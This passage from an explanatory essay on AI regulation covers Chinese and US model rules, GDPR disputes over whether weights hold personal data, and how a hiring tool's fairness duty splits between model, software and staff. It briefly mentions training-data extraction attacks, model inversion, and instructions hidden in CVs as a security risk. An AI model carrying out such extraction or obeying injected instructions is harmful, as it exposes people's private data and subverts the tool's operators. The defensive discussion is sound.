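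These are in effect requirements on models, although they appear in rules for services. The Chinese authorities wrote them down explicitly, so they do not depend on the transfer claim. Registration also solves part of the downstream builder's problem, since a small firm can check whether a model is on a list much more easily than it can examine the training data. But the document also requires the service to check each user's input for safety and to maintain a list of forbidden keywords. If a company runs the refusal test on its whole service, a good keyword filter could presumably get a service with a weak model past the 95% mark. The score would then measure the whole system, even though the document describes it as the model's.

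China also places the duty to mark AI-generated content, which Article 50 covers, on the service. Since September 2025, separate labelling rules have required service providers to add labels that people can notice and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files.

### A US purchasing rule about language models

The US federal government set requirements for models in a different way, as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, told agencies how to do this in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts, so companies that sell nothing to the federal government have no duty under the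 memorandum.

The order and the memorandum are about language models, so in form they set a rule for models. But the memorandum relies mostly on documents from the vendor rather than on agencies testing the bare model. At a minimum, agencies ask for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. Where they need to know more, they can ask about training, system prompts, content filters, bias test results, the controls available to the agency, and changes other companies made to the model. The government does not generally ask for the weights.

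Several of these items belong to the system, and the neutrality principle itself gives a good reason for this. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A reply that argues for one side of a political question may therefore break the principle in one product and comply with it in another that shows the user the instruction behind the reply. Testing the model alone could reveal a slant in the training, but not whether the user could see where the slant came from.

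The vendor often did not train the model. It may be a reseller, or a contractor that has added its own instructions and filters, and the memorandum allows for this by covering third-party modifications in its questions. Such a vendor can describe its own changes but depends on the developer for information about training. A vendor that cannot get this information may lose the sale, so the rule puts some pressure on developers that never sign a federal contract themselves.

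## Do data protection duties on a service reach the model inside it?

A company can often comply with a rule for AI systems by changing something other than the model, such as a filter or a notice. Data protection law is a harder case because people may object to what the model itself contains. If a language model has memorised someone's phone number, a filter can stop a chatbot from displaying it, but the number may still be in the weights.

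The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People have the right to access the data an organisation holds about them, to have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, to have the data erased. These rights are easy to apply to the shop's customer database, because an employee can find the customer's row and copy, correct or delete it.

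OpenAI told four Canadian privacy authorities that removing one person's information from a trained model is infeasible for now. Their findings appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI explained that training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. The influence of any one web page is therefore spread across the weights, unlike a database row that can be deleted, and OpenAI has no record of which text changed which weight.

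The training text is at least readable, but it is hard to search because it has no index and many people share a name. OpenAI shows people only the data it can link to them alone, for example through an email address or telephone number. When it can't make that link, it tells them only whether their name occurs in the data.

### Hamburg's answer: the model stores no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concluded that language models store no personal data. Storing a model is therefore not a data protection matter, and nobody has a right to access, correct or erase anything in the model itself. These rights apply to the system, especially to what users type and what the chatbot answers. On this view, a service's duty to honour the three rights does not extend to the model inside it.

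HmbBfDI's main argument concerns how models handle text. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. It would cut the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how the pieces relate to each other. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). HmbBfDI considers these relationships patterns of language, not information about Mia.

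It compares these fragments with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas "ller" does not.

The comparison seems to imply that a customer list on a disk contains no personal data, since the list also consists of characters that occur in countless other files. But the list does contain personal data because of how those characters are arranged. HmbBfDI replies to a related objection, that a model resembles an encrypted file, by saying that no key restores the complete training data. That is true, but a model can lose nearly all of its training data and still retain a fact about Mia.

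### The European board's answer: it depends

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, took a different position that December. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's authority requested, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when only software can read it.

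Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. The EDPB sets two conditions for treating a model as anonymous if its developers did not design it to reveal personal data. The likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

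A filter may not be enough to meet the first condition. The EDPB notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make queries less likely to reveal personal data without reducing the risk from someone with direct access to the model. Its assessment therefore includes direct access even if the company has safeguards at deployment. The authorities also look at how the developer made the model, including which sources it chose, what it removed from them, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

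Even so, the weights alone are not quite enough to test this requirement. The EDPB accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that anybody can download and one that only a company's employees can use. The same weights could be anonymous inside the company but not once it publishes them.

| Question | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models contain personal data? | No | Some do, and authorities decide case by case |
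| Where do duties apply? | To training and to the system's inputs and outputs | Also to the model, unless it is anonymous |
| Does unlawful training affect later use by another company? | No | It may, unless the model is anonymous |

Neither document settles the law. HmbBfDI wrote its paper to stimulate debate and noted that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on language models. The EDPB addressed its opinion to the national authorities, which are supposed to take the utmost account of it when they investigate.

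### How much does memorisation prove?

HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, including information about people, but doubts that this shows storage in the legal sense, partly because a model can produce a true statement by coincidence. This is a good objection for some kinds of data. For example, if a company's email addresses all have the form firstname.lastname, a model can guess an employee's address even if it wasn't in the training data.

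It is a poor objection for long, arbitrary strings. Suppose a prompt contains only a person's name, and the next ten digits should be their phone number. A model with no information about the number would give each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so it would produce the whole number about once in ten billion attempts. If it instead gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the whole number appears with probability

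0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The prompt doesn't contain the number, so the information must come from the weights.

HmbBfDI's other reason is the effort needed to extract personal data from a model. Under the Court's case law, data count as personal only if somebody could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate cost or labour. One research team reported spending only $200 on an extraction attack, but HmbBfDI replied that this covered 25 million queries and not the expertise, the time, or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of partial training data. It added that getting round a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

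But researchers need the training data to prove that a model memorised something, whereas someone who wants a stranger's phone number can test the number a model gives by calling it. The EDPB also points out that users may obtain personal data by accident.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position shortly after the Hamburg paper. It argued that a language model contains only the small amount of personal data that it memorised because the data occurred often in training, and that retrieving the data requires a suitable prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position resembles the EDPB's approach and explains why a model may contain a celebrity's birthday but not those of most private people.

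Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since contradicted Hamburg on the facts, at least in emphasis. When it opened a public consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

Tests are better at finding memorised data than at ruling it out. COMPL-AI, whose memorisation test every model passed, acknowledges this limit. The EDPB similarly warns that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model can withstand those attacks. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document why the claim is justified. If an authority cannot confirm this from the documents, it may find that the company has failed to show compliance.

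### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

The disagreement matters to companies that use models they did not train. If the language model in the shop's chatbot contains personal data that its developer had no legal basis to use, HmbBfDI holds only the developer responsible, so the shop can keep using the chatbot.

Under the EDPB's opinion, whoever is responsible for the personal data in the chatbot should have made an appropriate check before using the model. Authorities would ask whether the check considered where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. They would expect a more thorough check if the chatbot posed greater risks to the people in the training data. A small firm could look up such findings if regulators published them, as with China's list of registered models, so the duty may be manageable.

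Companies often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people affected. Unlawful training counts against the company in this balance, but the EDPB says authorities should also consider filters that the company cannot bypass and that may prevent disclosure. A filter outside the model can therefore help to justify using the model, even if it can't make the model anonymous.

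If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The GDPR would still apply to the messages the shop's customers type. If the model is not anonymous and the developer deploys it itself, the authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful.

The authorities can also act directly against the developer. They can fine it, temporarily restrict its processing or make it erase the unlawful part of the data. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. When judging proportionality, they may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. This power can extend to the model's weights because of a rule about personal data, not because requirements on a service automatically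 apply to its model.

### Blocking an answer instead of deleting the data

The EDPB's ChatGPT task force concluded in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. The Canadian investigation, which applied Canadian privacy laws rather than the GDPR, shows what a regulator may accept when a developer says deletion is impossible. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

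If someone shows that ChatGPT has made a false statement about them, OpenAI may try to correct the model through fine-tuning. If that fails, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, and filters check prompts and answers for those details. OpenAI handles deletion requests the same way and also removes the information from future training runs.

The Canadian authorities accepted that blocking might be the only workable substitute for correction, since ChatGPT doesn't take its answers from a database of facts. But they found that OpenAI would not correct or block information it could not link to the person making the request, and that it had no evidence of how often it could make that link. They concluded that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their data.

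OpenAI then said it had begun masking names, phone numbers and other identifiers in data before training its models on it. It also said it could now block one detail about a public figure without blocking everything else, and could respond to a correction request by prompting ChatGPT to search the web for current information. Web search seems to improve accuracy. When OpenAI tested GPT-5-Thinking on writing biographies, the model's hallucination rate was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it.

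The *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the authorities drew different conclusions from these changes. The federal commissioner considered all the complaints conditionally resolved. Quebec's authority agreed about people's rights to access, correction and deletion, but not about consent. The British Columbia and Alberta authorities found the new measures insufficient because OpenAI's models are based on scraped data for which the company does not have, and cannot get, consent.

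Changes to the service can therefore satisfy some regulators when the complaint is about what a chatbot says, but they can't supply consent that the developer didn't get when it collected the data. Even the federal commissioner's conclusion depended on the masked training data and OpenAI's retirement of both older models, as well as on blocking.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The first major European case began with a fault in the service. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the investigation followed press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there.

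But the authority's concerns also included the legal basis for training, which had finished before the service existed. It suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions that included a public information campaign. OpenAI restored the service after telling people more about how it used their data, but Sun and colleagues see a possible gap, because the personal data at issue may already have been in GPT-3.5, where these remedies could not affect it.

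In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for five breaches. OpenAI had not reported the data leak to the authority, had not shown a legal basis for training before it started, had given people inadequate information, had no system to check users' ages and had not run the campaign it had earlier been told to run. Only the legal-basis breach concerned how OpenAI made its models. The authority also ordered a six-month media campaign, which would have informed the public but left the weights unchanged.

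Tribunale di Roma (2026), a first-instance judgment, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority on cross-border matters. Ireland's authority became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then, but the court held that the authority should have transferred the case.

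The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations. An article for Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) describes the Italian findings as difficult to contest on the merits, but no court has tested them. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether restricting a service can remedy unlawful training.

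The case shows how slowly the law moves compared with models. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024, before the fine, and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the judgment. An order to delete either model would have come too late to matter much. OpenAI keeps scraped web text for longer, to train later models and repeat earlier experiments. The stored data may therefore be a better target for a complaint about training than the service or any particular model.

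### Clearview AI's database and its algorithm

Clearview AI, a US company, sells a facial recognition service built on photographs from the internet. An algorithm converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, the system compares a new faceprint with those in Clearview's database. Without a database, the algorithm could compare two photographs but could not identify the person in either.

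The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data and settled in May 2022. The ACLU's *Proposed Consent Order* (2022) permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies nationwide free or paid access to its database of faceprints, although Common Dreams (2022) reports an exception for banks. The order made no finding on the merits, and Clearview admitted no wrongdoing.

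The settlement left Clearview free to sell the algorithm without its 20 billion images. Its chief executive told Security Management that it would continue to do so in a "consent-based manner". Selling the algorithm alone addresses the complaint that strangers could identify people in the street, because a shop that buys only the algorithm can recognise only the faces in its own records. It does not help people who object that Clearview used their photographs in training, which involved up to three billion images according to Sun and colleagues.

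Clearview had argued that the algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the data. AlienChat's developers argued nearly the opposite, that their app was neutral and the fault lay in the model. Clearview's argument was less effective abroad. Sun and colleagues report that the company could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

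Data protection laws can apply as soon as a company collects a photograph. Alberta's privacy commissioner, for example, asserted authority over Clearview because the company did business in the province and collected, used and disclosed residents' information. If a company collected the photographs unlawfully, keeping the algorithm separate from the database is no defence.

If a European customer wanted only Clearview's algorithm, it would also matter under the EDPB's opinion whether anyone could recover a recognisable face from it. The EDPB expects companies to test for attacks such as model inversion, which reconstructs training examples from a model's responses. If the likelihood of recovering anyone's data were insignificant, the customer could run the algorithm even though Clearview had trained it unlawfully, but the customer would still need a legal basis for every face it scanned.

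## How can a system guideline be translated into model requirements?

Developers can derive model requirements from a system guideline by identifying what it demands of the whole system, deciding how each component will contribute, and writing down what remains for the model. Engineers routinely do this for ordinary parts, as when LSU's spacecraft designers divide a mass limit among subsystems. This is harder for trained models because nobody specifies their behaviour line by line. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) found little work that tried to derive such requirements systematically.

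*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed method, which comes from the University of York. Its six stages lead from a safety requirement on a whole system to checks on the deployed product. Researchers have applied it to systems that recommend sepsis treatment, raise wildfire alerts and brake for pedestrians. The York team designed it mainly for conventional models, such as image classifiers, and not for language models. The order of its stages carries over to language models, but most of its measurements don't.

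Suppose a software firm builds a tool on another company's language model to screen job applications, and a rail operator buys it to help choose operations controllers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts the relevant facts from each CV and the job description and converts them into numbers it can compare. It then scores and ranks the applicants and proposes a shortlist, and human resources staff make the final decision. One language model can do several of the software's tasks at once.

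### Who must comply, and where

The firm first has to find out who the rule applies to and what it covers. Singapore's fair hiring guidelines hold employers responsible, so the duty falls on the rail operator. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for hiring tools on the software firm. The four-fifths rule, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, concerns the outcome of hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, that is a reason to investigate possible bias. For example, if an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the second group's rate is 60% of the first's.

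Broad duties also need to be made specific enough to check. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break down the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of hiring tools. The questions cover, for instance, which languages the tool accepts, how the firm checked any translation, and which facts about a candidate the firm assumes will predict job performance. Most of the answers have to come from the software firm because they concern choices it made. In their scenario, the firm does not train the model further, so the questions about data governance focus on the data it uses for testing. This is close to the narrow reading of Article 10, under which the firm does not have to vouch for the text the developer used to train the model. Punzi and colleagues have yet to study how well the questions work for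 real users.

The next step is to describe the workplace. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes interviewing the people who will use a tool, be accountable for it or be affected by its decisions, and recording the results in a short "Context Brief". Its example is a rail operator with about 1,000 employees that recruits controllers across 20 regions. The operator's staff want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether they will rely on it too much, and whether it shifts liability onto them.

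The brief also lists what Holmes and colleagues call linking mechanisms, the routes by which a system's behaviour leads to an outcome. One is that busy HR staff get used to trusting the top-ranked candidates, so a small scoring error decides who gets an interview. Another is that the tool may select for skills other than those a controller needs when trains stop running. A general test of the model's fairness or accuracy would not detect either. The rail operator is hypothetical, so the example shows the kind of result the method produces, but not whether it leads to better decisions.

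The workplace can even change what testers should measure. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which uses a hiring tool as one of its examples. If staff will review the tool's recommendations, the kit suggests comparing groups by the share of their qualified applicants that the tool recommends, since staff can still weed out weak candidates. If nobody will review them, it suggests comparing groups by the share of their recommended applicants who are qualified. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a tester who doesn't know whether staff will review the recommendations can't choose the right one.

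### Dividing the rule among the components

The firm then lists every component that could cause, prevent or repair a violation. The software that reads CVs could lose part of an applicant's work history because of an unusual layout. A filter could remove names and other signs of an applicant's sex before the model reads the CV. The model could score women lower than equally good men. HR staff could select a good candidate despite a low score, or overlook one with a high score.

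People outside the technical team belong on the list too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of responsibilities at each stage of a system's life for an organisation's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. In the rail operator's case, a manager who allows staff 30 seconds per application affects the outcome as much as any software.

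The four-fifths rule makes it possible to divide the requirement with simple arithmetic. At each stage of hiring, divide the share of women who get through by the share of men who do. Since each stage sees only the people whom the previous stage let through, the ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios:

*R* = *R*(software) × *R*(model) × *R*(staff).

Suppose the software that reads CVs has a ratio of 0.98, and the operator's records show a ratio of 0.92 for its staff. For the whole process to reach 0.8, the model's ratio must be at least

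0.8 / (0.98 × 0.92) ≈ 0.89.

If the model's ratio were exactly 0.8, the ratio for the whole process would be 0.72, so the model needs a stricter limit than the system. In the error-rate formula, by contrast, a good filter allows a chatbot's model a looser limit than the system. The operator could also relax the model's limit by having staff reread the applications just below the cut-off, if this brings more of the wrongly rejected women back in.

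The staff's 0.92 is the least reliable number here, because it comes from before they had the tool. If they start accepting the ranking without much thought, their ratio may move closer to 1, but they will also stop correcting the model's mistakes. If the tool's summaries make some candidates look worse to them, their ratio may fall. The firm can start from the old figure but should expect to replace it.

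A bias problem in the finished tool does not always require a different model. IMDA advises developers to consider changing the parts they control more easily before they retrain or replace a model. They can remove certain characteristics from the CVs or instruct the model to disregard them. But other details may reveal the same characteristics. IMDA points out that "completed National Service" implies that a candidate is male and Singaporean. If a filter removes only the word "male", the model must still disregard such details.

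Other kinds of rule divide differently. The table gives a typical split, which a particular design can change.

| Kind of rule | The model's usual share | The usual share of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is wrong in any context | Nearly the whole rule: it should not produce the content | Filters and monitoring as a second layer |
| Bias | Similar scores for applications that differ only in irrelevant traits | Selection criteria, cut-off, removal of personal details, staff decisions |
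| Disclosure | Usually none; if applicants can chat with it, not claiming to be human | A notice to applicants, and information about how the employer used the tool |
| Human oversight | Useful confidence scores or reasons, if the design relies on them; not concealing its actions | Enough time and authority to overrule the tool, and a record of when staff do |
| Security | Some resistance to instructions hidden in a CV | Limits on what the tool can do, separation of untrusted text, access controls |
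| Documentation | None for the model itself; its provider supplies facts about training, tests and weaknesses | The firm's documentation of the tool and instructions for the employer |

No test of the model's answers could show whether its provider has met the duty in the last row. The middle rows need the most work, because the model's share depends on what the firm and the employer decide.

### Writing down the model's share

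Once the firm knows what the model has to contribute, it has to write this down in a testable form. The York team's example is a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide this by the number of signs a car passes in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.

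The car's camera records each sign in many video frames, so the detector doesn't need to recognise it in every one. Based on the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance, the York team requires the detector to recognise a stop sign in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false alarms to less than 1% of frames and errors in the sign's position to 1.2 metres.

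These requirements would apply to a detector built with any technology. The team then translates them into mean average precision, a measure used by people who train such models. It reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them. The model must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when signs are partly covered. The engineers have to justify this translation, which they can do by asking experts to review it or by simulating a car whose detector meets the requirement and checking whether the car behaves safely. The numbers are illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise measures is still an open problem.

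For the hiring tool, the model's part of the requirement could be that, when it scores pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, the share of women who score above the cut-off must be at least 0.89 times the share of men who do. This requirement would apply to CVs in the languages the tool accepts, with the firm's current prompt and cut-off, and would assume that the other two ratios are at least 0.98 and 0.92. Without these conditions, nobody could tell when 0.89 was no longer the right threshold.

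Several companies have to keep these assumptions true. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), by Kelly, Zafar and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, proposes handling this with design contracts. In a design contract, a company guarantees something provided that certain assumptions hold, and each assumption becomes a requirement on the company that can make it true. In the paper's example, the provider of a component that recognises traffic signs can guarantee proper documentation only if the model's developer supplies information about how the model was trained and the company that integrates the component into the car explains how the parts interact.

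Contracts for the hiring tool could look like this:

| Company | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | The tested version stays available for a year, and customers learn of known weaknesses | The firm uses the model as the documentation describes |
| Software firm | A ratio of at least 0.87 for the software and the model together | The model's version has not changed, and the operator uses the tool only for controller jobs |
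| Rail operator | A ratio of at least 0.92 for its staff, and a record of every time they overrule the tool | The software firm's guarantee holds |

The two ratios multiply to 0.8, so if all the guarantees and assumptions hold, the whole process passes the four-fifths test. The model's provider promises nothing about fairness in hiring, which seems realistic for a company with thousands of customers. The software firm has to check for itself whether the model is good enough.

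But contracts need numbers, and Kelly and colleagues concede that precise measures of fairness and transparency are lacking. The four-fifths rule provides a number, but no comparable measure exists for whether HR staff can understand the reasons behind a score. The firm and the operator would therefore have to agree on a cruder test, such as whether staff can spot deliberately planted errors.

### Testing the model, then the tool

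The firm can test the model's share by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the trait in question. Asenion, a company that tests AI systems, did something similar in an assurance pilot that IMDA ran with the AI Verify Foundation. It examined a screening tool from the Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview, which scores candidates' answers to interview questions. Asenion created artificial candidates who gave the same answers but differed in sex and race, then applied the four-fifths rule to their scores. IMDA's account of the case describes the method but omits the scores, so readers cannot tell from it how fair the tool was.

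Because the answers are the same, candidates' qualifications can't explain a gap. For the same reason, the method can't detect whether a tool undervalues the kinds of answers or careers that are more common among women. To detect that, the firm needs real or realistic applications and a reliable judgement of who is qualified. IMDA recommends both kinds of test where the data allow it.

Tests also have to be large enough. Suppose a fair model passes half of all applicants, and the firm tests it on 100 men and 100 women with unrelated applications. The ratio will fall below 0.89 by chance about one time in five. With 2,000 of each, it would do so less than once in 1,000 tests. Matched pairs need fewer applications, because most of the variation between candidates cancels out. IMDA's rule of thumb of 100 to 200 prompts for a broad topic is reasonable for finding obvious problems, but that is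 therefore too few for checking a ratio like this one.

Rare failures take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts for each type of risk, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%. IMDA sets a threshold of zero failures on benchmarks for illegal content such as child sexual exploitation material, and rightly adds that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

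After the model passes its tests, the firm has to test the complete tool. The York method includes tests of the model in its final setting, because putting a model into a product can change how well it works. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate than the original, so engineers have to repeat the tests on the car's hardware. Similarly, the software that reads CVs for a hiring tool may cut off long documents that the model handled well in its own test.

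IMDA recommends the opposite order, because its guidance is meant for applications that are already complete. Testers first examine the whole application's outputs, then test individual components to find the source of any failure. They should test components even if the outputs look good, since a correct result can hide a fault. For example, the hiring tool might rank the right person first because of a detail unrelated to the job. Testers can examine a component separately, or switch it off and observe what changes.

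Some requirements are impossible to test on a computer. Holmes and colleagues distinguish questions that testers can answer by simulation from those that require observing people at work. Over-reliance under time pressure requires observation. The rail operator would have to record how often staff overrule the ranking, in whose favour, and whether they read the application before or after the tool's summary. It needs these records to replace the assumed 0.92 for staff with a measured figure and recalculate the model's share.

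Independent assessors can check the whole chain. Kim and colleagues designed a process in which assessors interview the people involved at each stage, examine the data, models and test results, and recommend improvements. They tried the process on a tool for tagging documents at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the process. The assessors found problems specific to each system. Kim and colleagues describe this as early evidence and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. But this kind of assessment can find a missing or unrealistic assumption, such as the staff's ratio, that no benchmark would reveal.

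### When something changes

The result of this work is valid only while its assumptions hold. The York method therefore includes a log of assumptions about the equipment, the surrounding software and the inputs the model will receive. Engineers monitor whether these still hold and repeat the relevant steps if they don't. For the hiring tool, reasons to repeat steps would include a new version of the language model, a changed prompt, a new type of job, or CVs in another language.

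The firm can automate part of this. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), developers of systems built on language models increasingly write their requirements directly as tests, with example cases, scoring rules and thresholds, and run them throughout the system's life. When the provider updates the model, the firm can rerun the test of the 0.89 threshold overnight. It can't retest the staff's 0.92 that quickly, because measuring it takes months of hiring decisions.

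Sometimes the requirement itself is wrong. Researchers applied the York method to an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, but using the tool revealed hazards that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of it on the tissue map. A better score on the original test would not have helped, and the team had to return to its list of hazards. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes this step part of the method, using failures to explore alternative requirements for the data, the model and the whole system together. Similarly, if good controllers keep ending up at the bottom of the rail operator's ranking, the selection criteria may be at fault even if the model applies them perfectly.

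### Cost, secrecy and unknown uses

This work is expensive. Few small firms can answer 488 questions, interview staff and test thousands of applications, and Kim and colleagues note that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assessment. A few simple tests are probably enough for a tool that suggests wording for job advertisements. IMDA likewise recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk, and sets no universal pass mark.

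A hiring tool is different, because a mistake can deny someone a job and the same mistake may affect thousands of applicants. The firm can also spread the cost of testing. If it sells the tool to 200 employers, it can test the software and the model once, and each employer then has to check only whether the assumptions fit its own workplace. Assuming that every system rule applies to the model is cheaper for the firm, but it doesn't show that the resulting number is right. With a threshold of 0.8 for the model, the rail operator would have violated the four-fifths rule even though the model passed its test.

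Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Punzi and colleagues point out that the AI Act guarantees downstream firms only a subset of the documentation that authorities can see. Only the authorities receive the details of how a provider trained its model and why it made its main design choices. The written agreements under Article 25 could fill the gap, but the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms it is supposed to recommend for them.

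The Fraunhofer proposal assumes a more cooperative supplier. Its sample requirements include documentation of the training data, the training method and its settings. A carmaker that buys millions of parts may be able to insist on this documentation, but a small software firm that uses a leading language model probably can't. If the model's provider refuses, the design contract lacks its most important assumption.

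The firm can partly work around the gap because it can measure what the model does without the provider's confidential information. Even with a closed model, it can remove one detail at a time from a CV and see how the score changes. With an open model, it can also analyse more directly which details influenced the score. The firm can't learn from either test whether the provider will change the model next month, so the most valuable promise it could get may be that the provider will keep the version fixed and give advance notice of updates.

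The hardest objection is that developers of a general-purpose model don't know how others will use it. For example, they can't derive requirements from a rail operator's hiring process that doesn't exist yet. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, add that the same model may be fit for purpose in one system and not in another, so a single score can't establish in advance whether it is fit for purpose.

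Car engineers have the same problem with parts like the rear-axle motor. They assume a context of use, derive the part's requirements from it, and state the assumptions so that buyers can compare them with the real car. A model's provider could do the same for a few common uses. For ranking documents against written criteria, for example, it could publish the model's ratio between groups with names visible, with names removed, and with names and other revealing details removed. It could also state that it assumes a person reviews every rejection.

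The software firm would then look up the result that matches its tool. If the rail operator's staff read only the shortlist, the assumption that they review rejections doesn't hold, and the firm would have to run its own test or persuade the operator to change its process.

This answers the objection only in part. No provider can describe every use of a language model. Providers may also choose assumptions that are easy to meet, or rule out sensitive uses such as hiring, which protects them but doesn't help the firm. Published results also can't cover prompts that the firm hasn't written yet. Assumed contexts work best for rules whose effect varies little between products. For the middle rows of the table above, such as bias and oversight, they can save the firm some work and warn it about likely problems, but the firm still has to derive the model requirements itself once it knows who will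 use the tool.
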